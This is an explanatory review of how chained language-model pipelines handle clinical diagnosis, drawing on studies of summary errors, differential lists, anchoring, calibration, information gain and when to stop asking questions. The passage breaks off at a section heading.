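The reader picks the most probable diagnosis for each possible text t. If S is a summary written from X, then A(S) ≤ A(X) always holds, because many original texts can lead to the same summary, and a reader who has only the summary must treat them all alike.

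Take 100 patients whose summaries are identical once the calf is missing. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity they leave out pneumonia:

| | Clot in the lung | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| One calf swollen | 32 | 8 |
| Neither calf swollen | 15 | 45 |

A reader with the full text does best by answering "clot" for the first row and "heart failure" for the second, which is right for 77 of the 100 patients. With the summary alone, the reader has to give all 100 the same answer. The better choice is "heart failure", which is right for 53 and misses all 47 clots.

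The summarising model may use its general medical knowledge to decide which facts matter, but that knowledge does not include information about this patient. The lost information can be recovered only from new evidence, such as an answer to a further question or another look at the original text.

The inequality concerns an ideal reader, which real models are not, so LLaMA-2 could do better with less text. A summary helps when removing distracting text improves accuracy more than losing facts reduces it. A developer who doesn't know which effect is larger can pass on both the summary and the original, as AMIE's 2024 design did by giving the conversation to all three calls. Some designers deliberately withhold the original so that the answer depends on the written reasoning, and they accept the risk of losing facts.

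### How often summaries drop or invent facts

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), a study of newborn intensive care, clearly defines the errors it counts. An omission is an item that the record has evidence for but the summary leaves out. An unsupported assertion is a fact in the summary that appears nowhere in the record. Most other studies call this a hallucination. A contradiction is an item on which the record and the summary disagree.

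*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which reported the lowest published rates. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

Even a small error rate per sentence adds up over a whole note. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being invented, a 30-sentence note would contain at least one invention about 36% of the time, and a serious one about 18% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, so the real percentages may be lower.

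Other studies find much higher hallucination rates. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) reports rates of 23–25% for summaries of stroke procedures. The most common hallucination, at about 45% of the total, was naming the wrong side of the body. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) reports that published rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differ in their models, their source texts and what they count as an error, so an average of these figures would mean little. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

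The news article *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17% of a Google health agent's summaries. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because a safety gap need not be an omission or an invention.

For a chain, the kind of error matters as much as the rate. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) examined summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients. Raters described more omissions than inaccuracies. But several times, a summary listed a drug as given when a doctor had said it was under consideration or ready to give. Two of the 31 summaries had events in the wrong order. For the breathless woman, an ordering error could put the swollen calf before the operation and weaken the case for a clot.

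The raters also marked sound inferences as hallucinations. One patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the model wrote "hepatic encephalopathy", a brain disorder caused by liver disease, though nobody on the call had mentioned it. The diagnosis may well have been correct, but a later call to the model would receive it as a finding, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

Omissions and inventions are not always dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found both in summaries of 100 emergency visits, but reported that the average error had a low potential for harm. Doctors' own summaries are imperfect too. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physician-written notes scored 4.16 out of 5 for completeness and model-written notes scored 4.00. The difference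 was larger for correctness, where physicians' notes scored 4.90 and the model's 4.52.

### Reasoning step by step over clinical notes

A developer could skip the summary and ask the model to reason through the notes in a single call. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found that this usually lowers accuracy. They ran 95 models on 87 sets of real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing, extracting facts, assigning medical codes, answering questions and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to work step by step first.

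82 of the 95 models did worse with the step-by-step instruction. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than one point. The weakest fifth of models lost about 10% of their scores on average and the strongest fifth about 6%. Scores also fell with four other pairs of prompts, which the researchers tried on four of the models.

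Wu and colleagues propose that errors accumulate in long reasoning and that the reasoning departs from the notes. To test the first idea, they sorted each model's responses by length and compared them with direct answers to the same items. GPT-4o lost roughly 5 points where its reasoning was shortest and 15 where it was longest. To test the second, they used software to extract the medical concepts from each note and each reasoning text. The loss was smaller when the reasoning covered more of a note's concepts. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

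These are correlations. A model may write at length because it is already confused, and it may cover more concepts when the notes are easy to follow. The coverage result is consistent with the argument for a separate summary call that keeps the findings in view, but the study tested only single calls.

The researchers also had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for errors in the reasoning on three prediction and diagnosis tasks. It found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23–28% of those from three open models. Omissions were rare except in Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly to answer questions, which left out important facts 88% of the time. A clinician who checked a sample agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The confirmed errors included old conditions that the model treated as current, which a separate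 field for history might help to prevent.

Some of the overall drop may come from badly formatted answers rather than medical errors, because many of the tasks are scored on exact format or overlap with a reference text. The comparison is also weak evidence against reasoning models. The study includes eight sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with its trained reasoning switched on and off. When the prompt asked only for the answer, every size scored higher with reasoning on. The version with eight billion parameters scored 40.0 with reasoning and 33.9 without.

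## Forming the differential

This stage turns the summary into a ranked list of rival explanations, ideally with the evidence for and against each and a probability.

For the breathless woman, before she has mentioned her operation or her calf, the output might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Heart attack four years ago; worse lying flat | Feels warm | 0.5 |
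| Clot in the lung | Sudden onset | No chest pain | 0.3 |
| Pneumonia | Cough; feels warm | Sudden onset | 0.2 |

The first call in the earlier example put pneumonia second. Here the sudden onset counts for more, so the clot moves ahead of it.

The probabilities add information to the ranking. Heart failure comes first but is as likely to be wrong as right, and a 0.3 chance of a clot is high enough to act on because an untreated clot can kill. The probabilities add up to 1 because the list assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true. She could have two of them at once, or something that isn't on the list.

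### Why list rivals before choosing

If a model names its answer first, that answer is in its context as it writes the rest of the text, which may do little more than justify it. Asking for competing answers first delays the choice. It also makes the model write down evidence against its leading answer, and later calls can use that evidence.

But a ranked list has a first item too. If x is the summary and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the diagnoses in the order the model writes them, then

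P(d₁, d₂, d₃ | x) = P(d₁ | x) · P(d₂ | x, d₁) · P(d₃ | x, d₁, d₂).

When the model lists three diagnoses in order of likelihood, it picks the first, d₁, with no alternatives in context, much as it would if it were prompted for a single diagnosis. It then writes the other two with d₁ in context, so it may just be adding alternatives to a choice it has already made. A developer could instead ask for the diagnoses in alphabetical order and have the model rank them in a later call, although the first one listed would still be in context when the model writes the others.

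### Top-k accuracy

Researchers usually score a differential by its top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k items. If rᵢ is the position of the correct diagnosis in case i, and there are N cases, then

top-k accuracy = (number of cases with rᵢ ≤ k) / N.

The woman has a clot, which is second on her list, so the list counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy and right for top-2 and top-3. For the same lists, the score never falls as k grows, so a top-10 figure is always at least as high as a top-3 figure. The score is also unaffected by the other items on the list, so a list with the right diagnosis and nine absurd ones gets the same top-10 score as a list with the right diagnosis and nine sensible alternatives.

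### Telling a model to reason like a doctor

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether models diagnose better when prompted to imitate doctors' ways of reasoning. They used 518 diagnostic questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with the multiple-choice options removed. Each prompt gave an instruction and two worked examples, and the model reasoned and answered in a single call.

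In one example, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless soon after a hip operation. The differential version lists six possible causes. It then cites the tiny bleeds in her skin as a sign that fat from the bone marrow is blocking her blood vessels, and gives that as the diagnosis.

| Reasoning style | What the prompt asked for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Step-by-step deduction | 46% | 76% |
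| Intuitive | Matching symptoms, signs and test results to diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | Working out the underlying physiology | 40% | 78% |
| Differential | Listing possible causes, then choosing | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Starting with a probability and updating it | 42% | 72% |

Listing rival diagnoses made GPT-3.5 clearly worse. For GPT-4, no difference from an ordinary chain of thought was statistically significant. In another test, on 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 got 34% right with the differential prompt and 38% with an ordinary chain of thought, a difference that could also be due to chance.

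Savage and colleagues' main finding is that GPT-4 could imitate clinical reasoning without losing accuracy. This does not show that differentials improve accuracy, and it should not be cited as evidence that they do. The benefit they propose is that a doctor can check the reasoning. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 responses, they found false logic in 65% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. A logical error is therefore a useful warning, but about a third of the wrong answers had no such error.

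They suggest three reasons why accuracy did not improve. GPT-4 may work too differently from a doctor to benefit from a doctor's methods. It may settle on an answer and then justify it in the requested style, which would be post hoc rationalisation. Or it may already have got as much as possible out of the information in each case. The third explanation fits the exam questions better than the journal cases, where more than 60% of the answers were wrong with either prompt.

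The Bayesian score may also reflect a flawed prompt. The prompt's second worked example assigns a final probability of 55% to a heart attack, but then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack.

More elaborate prompts have not reliably helped either. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) added three worked cases with reasoning to the prompt and combined each model's answers across shuffled orderings of the options. ChatGPT-4o's score on differentials fell from 68.6% to between 57% and 59%, depending on how they chose the worked cases. Llama 3.3's score rose by 2.4 points at most.

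### Differentials for 302 published cases

Even if listing rivals does not improve the first choice, the list may contain the right diagnosis when the first choice is wrong. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025). They gave 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to a version of AMIE that reads written cases instead of interviewing patients.

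Two of the twenty clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a differential without help. One then revised theirs using search engines and medical reference works, and the other could also use AMIE.

| Who wrote the list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
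| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

In about 30% of cases, AMIE listed the right diagnosis but did not rank it first. A later stage could improve the answer in these cases by reordering the list. In another 41% of cases, the right diagnosis was not on the list, so a later stage would have to find it.

AMIE's lists were longer than the clinicians', but it kept its lead, with an accuracy of 59.4%, when McDuff and colleagues cut each of its lists to the length of the clinician's list for the same case. Clinicians with AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, so they must sometimes have rejected correct suggestions. With AMIE's help, clinicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 with search alone.

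The model belongs to the GPT-4 generation, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest. McDuff and colleagues also caution that such puzzles are unlike ordinary practice. The study did not test AMIE giving a single diagnosis without listing alternatives, so it shows how good the lists were but not whether writing them helped.

### Scoring each stage separately

More recent studies score the differential and the final diagnosis separately. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four models each patient's history and asked for three diagnoses in order of likelihood. They then supplied examination results and asked for a final diagnosis. Half of the 56 cases were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half were relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage throughout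 the body.

For COPD, each model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23 to 25 of the 28 cases. Top-3 accuracy was exactly the same as top-1 accuracy for all four models. Whenever the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was missing from the list altogether, so the second and third places added nothing. The rare disease gave a different picture:

| Model (28 cases of relapsing polychondritis) | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among three | Final diagnosis correct |
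|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Doubao ended with 22 correct diagnoses, although only 12 of its lists had contained the right one. At least ten of its correct final answers were therefore not on its lists. A chain that limited the last call to the existing list would have missed them.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors behind the wrong final diagnoses. For the rare disease, the most common error was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that should have ruled something out. It made up 21 of the 61 errors they counted. The differential's "evidence against" column is meant to prevent this error, but the study did not test whether it does.

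*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) is the source of reports that chatbots fail at early diagnosis. The researchers took 21 models through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Failure rates often exceeded 80% for the differential and were lowest for the final diagnosis.

The scoring rule explains much of that figure. On the differential questions, the models had to select every condition that fitted, and a model failed a question if it missed any correct option or picked any wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model classifies each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the question right 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, a failure rate of about 80%.

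Chai and Zomorrodi used 36 cases from the same manual but gave partial credit. This scoring is too lenient because it counts only the share of correct options that a model selected and doesn't penalize wrong selections. The three older models they tested scored 62–72% on the differential and 97–98% on the final diagnosis.

In a regression by Rao and colleagues, models were still about 21 points less accurate on differential questions than on final diagnoses. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because models answer the final question after seeing the test results. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not compare the models with clinicians.

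Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too early. Their scores alone can't establish this, because selecting an extra condition counts as a failure just as missing one does. Better evidence comes from experiments that change what a model reads first.

### Anchoring and the order of the evidence

Anchoring is a well-known bias in human judgement. In the classic experiments, an arbitrary starting number pulled people's later estimates towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar effects in language models. In diagnosis, anchoring means holding on to the first hypothesis despite later evidence.

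*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that inferred a patient had HIV because he was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. Doctors also routinely prescribe those two drugs to prevent infections after chemotherapy. The model then stuck with a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed the more likely diagnosis of relapsed lymphoma.

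Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, tested anchoring with simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, and each interview opened with findings from a different condition. The model found the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other, although the prompt told it not to stop at one diagnosis. Each condition came first once, so the difference can't be due to one being easier to recognise.

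In a second experiment, the opening included either two symptoms that both conditions cause or two that only the first causes. With the shared symptoms, the model identified the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%, but it identified both conditions in only 32%, up from 27%. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that models may treat diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that support for one counts against another. Requiring the probabilities in a differential to add up to 1 imposes the same assumption.

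The order of the evidence matters even when a patient has only one disease. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) split 1,050 published cases into single findings and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Reordering the findings revealed before the evidence became sufficient changed 29.0–52.9% of the outcomes, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis or gave a diagnosis in only one of the two orders.

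Much of this effect seems to come from when the models commit to a diagnosis. In pairs where a model waited for sufficient evidence in both orders, its internal probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same, though its final answers still often differed. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also supports this explanation. GPT-5 mini answered immediately in 75% of cases when laboratory results came early, and far less often when the same results came later. A chain can prevent early commitment by delaying the differential until the model has the evidence, but it would still have to address the influence of whatever the model read first.

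Part of that influence may come from the way language models process text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes models trained to recall lists. A model that processed the list strictly from left to right strongly favoured the first items, while one that could process it in both directions did not. Recalling a list is much simpler than diagnosis, so this is at best a partial explanation.

### Do the stated probabilities match accuracy?

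*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. If the woman's differential were calibrated, heart failure would be the right diagnosis for half of patients with a list like hers.

A model states a probability by writing it as text, such as "0.5". That number can differ from the token probabilities the software uses to pick each word, and either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Doctors and later model calls normally receive only the stated number.

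Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, asked models to choose among 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses and to state a probability for each. In the 52 cases whose list contained the correct diagnosis, the results were:

| Model | Average probability of the chosen diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 0.81 | 77% |
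| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 0.75 | 75% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.67 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 31% |

GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was close to calibrated on average. With reasoning on, all 23 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90 were correct. The two small models, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, were overconfident by 26 and 30 percentage points. The usefulness of a stated probability therefore depends heavily on the model. The sample was small, and most of the cases came from published reports that the models may have seen in training.

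The probabilities a model gives also depend on how the prompt asks for them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error, which is an argument for a differential over a single answer. But the probabilities often added up to more than 1, so software may have to rescale them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities when they had to judge how well the evidence fitted a hypothesis before, rather than after, stating how likely the hypothesis was.

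Calibration is harder when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is when a system writes its first differential. Feng, Lu and colleagues tested seven open models by revealing one finding at a time. With thinking mode on, the models committed to an answer before the evidence was sufficient in 94–99.7% of cases. Turning it on also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy for all seven models, from 31 to 74 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures are based on token probabilities, so probabilities that the models state in their answers might behave differently.

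A list can also omit the right answer. In 18 further cases, Madrid-García and colleagues offered only incorrect candidates and "None of the above", which GPT-6 Sol never chose. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five leading models still picked one of the remaining answers 55–81% of the time. Prompts that stressed safety reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. Adding "something else" to the woman's differential would be sensible, but a model may give it almost no probability even when the listed diagnoses fit poorly.

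## Finding what is missing

A differential with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is still very uncertain. The gap stage searches for the missing fact that would best separate the candidates. The system then either asks for that fact or determines that it has enough information to stop.

No system can ask every question, because patients tire, tests cost money and some illnesses get worse by the hour. Designers therefore need a way to compare questions before asking them, and the usual method comes from information theory.

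### What a question is worth

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For a differential D with diagnoses d,

H(D) = −Σ_d P(d) log₂ P(d).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Three equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1.58 bits. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.49 bits, so this ranking reduces the uncertainty only slightly compared with no ranking.

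The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG(q) = H(D) − Σ_a P(a) H(D | a),

where a runs over the possible answers and H(D | a) is the entropy once the differential takes answer a into account.

A second breathless patient has the same three candidate diagnoses with the same probabilities, but has not yet said whether lying flat makes her breathing worse or whether she has a fever. All the numbers are invented. She would say yes to the question about lying flat with probability 0.8 if she had heart failure, 0.1 if she had a clot and 0.2 if she had pneumonia. The overall chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.47. A yes would raise the probability of heart failure to 0.85 and cut the entropy from 1.485 bits to 0.754. A no would leave the entropy at 1.471 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer,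 is 1.134 bits, so asking the question reduces the entropy by an expected 1.485 − 1.134, or about 0.35 bits.

| Question | "Yes" if heart failure | "Yes" if clot | "Yes" if pneumonia | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it worse when you lie flat? | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Do you have a fever? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Is one of your legs swollen? | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Do you get breathless on the stairs? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

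The last question can't help choose between the three explanations, though it sounds relevant, because its answer would be the same under all of them. The fever question is less informative than the one about lying flat, mainly because pneumonia, the disease it helps identify, is less likely to begin with.

The gain is an average, so a single answer can reduce the entropy by much less than expected. If the patient says that lying flat makes no difference, the entropy hardly changes. But the clot now leads the ranking with a probability of 0.51, and heart failure drops to 0.19.

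### What information gain leaves out

Entropy doesn't account for some diagnoses being far more dangerous to miss than others. In the table, the question about a swollen leg gains only 0.10 bits, because most patients would say no even if they had a clot. But a yes would raise the probability of a clot from 0.30 to 0.67. The fever question gains more than twice as much, yet it would leave that probability at either 0.22 or 0.33. A doctor worried that a clot could soon kill this patient would probably ask about her legs first.

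Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a system called CaRDI that scores questions by the harm they could prevent. Its loss is

L = λ · [first diagnosis wrong] + (1 − λ) · Ω,

where the bracket is 1 if the first diagnosis is wrong and 0 otherwise, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Ω is the share of plausible diagnoses missing from the final list. Severe diseases count double in Ω.

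In a test on synthetic patients, the researchers replaced entropy with this loss and changed nothing else in the system. Accuracy stayed at about 96%, but omissions of severe diseases fell from 39% to 30%, with slightly fewer questions. But the full system's final lists averaged 15 diagnoses, which may be too many for a doctor to use.

The formula also scores questions only against the diseases already in the differential. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small model to play Twenty Questions, with information gain as the reward. In one version, every candidate answer in the reward calculation was a mammal. "Is it a mammal?" therefore had no information gain, although it is an excellent question if the answer might be a fish. This version did worse than the untrained model when tested on other animals. Similarly,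 if a differential omits the right disease, a question that would reveal the omission can look worthless.

### Models that answer without asking

Information gain says what a good question would be. Whether models ask such questions, or any at all, is a matter for experiments.

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, turned medical exam questions into interviews. The model under test started with a patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn it could ask a question or choose one of the multiple-choice answers, while a second model played the patient by picking relevant facts from the record. Accuracy on the larger of the two question sets was as follows:

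| Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Could ask, with a separate confidence check | Had the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 52.0% | 33.0% | 45.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 | 54.5% | 55.4% | 66.1% | 79.7% |

The option to ask made three of the four models less accurate. Across both question sets, accuracy fell by a relative 11.3% on average, though GPT-4 improved slightly on each.

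In most cases the models asked no questions. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the record didn't contain, and these useless exchanges stayed in the context. For GPT-3.5, removing the repeats and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above the version that could not ask questions. So the replies contained useful information, but the model had trouble using it in the form of a conversation. This gives some support for summarising the dialogue in a separate call.

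The confidence check works much like a gap stage. Before each turn, the model writes its reasons and rates its confidence on a five-point scale, and the software combines three of these ratings. If the combined rating is too low, another model call writes a question. With this check, GPT-4 recovered a little under half of the difference in performance between having only the opening information and having the full record.

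Li and colleagues also gave the question-writing call the output of the check, and accuracy improved. The written reasons didn't make GPT-3.5 better at judging when to ask, but they did lead to better questions. This is fairly direct evidence that it helps to write down the gaps and pass them on to the next call, although it comes from one old model.

Later models have the same problem. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on diagnosing 468 cases, once with the whole case provided and once with only the main complaint, so that the models had to request everything else. Accuracy was 12.75 points lower on average when the models had to request the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 65.2% to 49.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 from 53.4% to 33.9%.

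Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that has to ask for information will usually end up with less of it. But the models didn't become more cautious when they had less information. Many diagnoses that were exactly right with the full record became plainly wrong rather than partly right. A stricter score, which also required the key evidence for and against the diagnosis, fell by about 24 points, so some of the correct diagnoses came without the findings that would justify them.

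### Gathering evidence and interpreting it

A wrong diagnosis after an interview can come from poor questions or from poor use of the replies. In 2024, AMIE's developers tried to separate these causes. In their trial, actors played 149 patients, and each patient had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor. The developers then had AMIE write lists of possible diagnoses from the doctors' transcripts.

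AMIE's differential diagnoses were about equally accurate whether it used the doctors' transcripts or its own, and both sets were more accurate than those the doctors had written. The developers concluded that AMIE matched the doctors at gathering information and surpassed them at interpreting it. They also cut the conversations short at various points and found that accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a doctor asked the questions.

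AMIE had special training in medical dialogue, which may be why it did better at this than the general models in MediQ. The comparison with doctors is limited because a model graded the differentials and the doctors could not examine anyone over text chat. AMIE also interpreted both sets of transcripts, so the result shows only that they were equally useful to AMIE, and the doctors' questions might be more useful to a doctor.

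### Paying for tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy against the cost of gathering information, since a brain scan costs more than asking a patient questions. Its Sequential Diagnosis benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A model or doctor reads two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

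Another model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what someone specifically requests. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In pilot studies it replied "Not Available" instead, which gave away that the test would not lead toward the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system's price list.

The Microsoft team also built MAI-DxO, in which a single model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities, and another picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks that the panel's requests are valid and consistent.

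| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' figure comes from 21 generalists who could not use search engines or consult anyone, and who attempted only the 56 newest cases. The journal also chooses cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

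The comparison between o3 alone and o3 in MAI-DxO is more useful here. Without a budget, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and saved about $3,100 per case, which was. So the procedure mostly made information cheaper to get for an already strong model, while weaker models gained significantly in accuracy.

Nori and colleagues write that o3 on its own "seemed to lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses it was considering, but not the ones that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong answer at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisoning in the hospital from the start and asked the patient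 about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, for a total cost of $795.

### When to stop

A system that asks good questions still has to decide when it has enough information. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained a model, DiagnosisGPT, to summarise the symptoms, retrieve candidate diseases, reason about each and assign confidences that add up to 1. If the highest confidence is above a threshold τ, the model gives that diagnosis. Otherwise it asks about another symptom.

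With τ = 0.5, the system would ask the second breathless patient at least one question, because the probability of heart failure starts at exactly 0.5. If she then said that lying flat makes no difference, the system would stop and diagnose a clot with a probability of 0.51, so the diagnosis would be about as likely to be wrong as right. With τ = 0.6, it would keep asking questions.

With a higher threshold τ, DiagnosisGPT asks more questions and is more accurate, but the gains in accuracy shrink quickly. On 1,148 cases from real online consultations, each with three candidate diagnoses, it got 56.9% right without asking any questions. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% with τ = 0.4, when it asked 0.7 questions per case, and to 62.4% with τ = 0.5, when it asked 1.8.

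A threshold is less reliable when the model's confidence is inaccurate, and models often misjudge how strong their evidence is. Feng and colleagues used cases that reveal one finding at a time, and marked the point in each case where the evidence first rules out all nine wrong candidates. They kept a case only if three other models agreed on that point.

All nine models tested often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in only 24.6%, but the larger and newer models often kept waiting after they had enough evidence, or never answered.

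Lack of medical knowledge does not explain the early answers, because when a model was still waiting at the marked point, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. The extra reasoning of thinking mode made Qwen3.8-27B answer too early in nearly all cases, up from 36.6% without it, and its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%.

The researchers also inserted text that carried no new information (an information gain of zero), either a finding that the model had already seen or something medically irrelevant. The next response differed between the two kinds of text in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model.

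Among the cases with premature answers, making the models wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points. In practice, that point isn't marked, so this is an upper limit on what better timing could achieve. Feng and colleagues also built a procedure in which a model proposes a diagnosis and the cited evidence is checked before the model submits it. This raised accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models.

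Other designs add a second condition to the threshold. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, let a system finish only if the entropy of its differential is low and it has consulted enough of the patient's record:

stop if H(t) < τ_H and V(t) > τ_V,

where V(t) is the share of the record's sections that the system has opened by step t. A model that is confident after reading two sections out of ten would have to continue. Both requirements loosen as the process goes on, and a limit on the number of steps prevents endless searching. Coverage is a crude measure, because opening a section doesn't mean using it, but a model can't satisfy it by sounding sure.

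CaRDI stops asking questions when the expected reduction in loss no longer justifies asking more, rather than at a fixed confidence threshold. To guard against overconfidence, it adds a safety margin based on how much it underestimated the loss in earlier cases. Without the margin, the system stopped sooner, and the actual loss exceeded its estimate in 37% of cases instead of 7%.

### Better questions by calculation and by training

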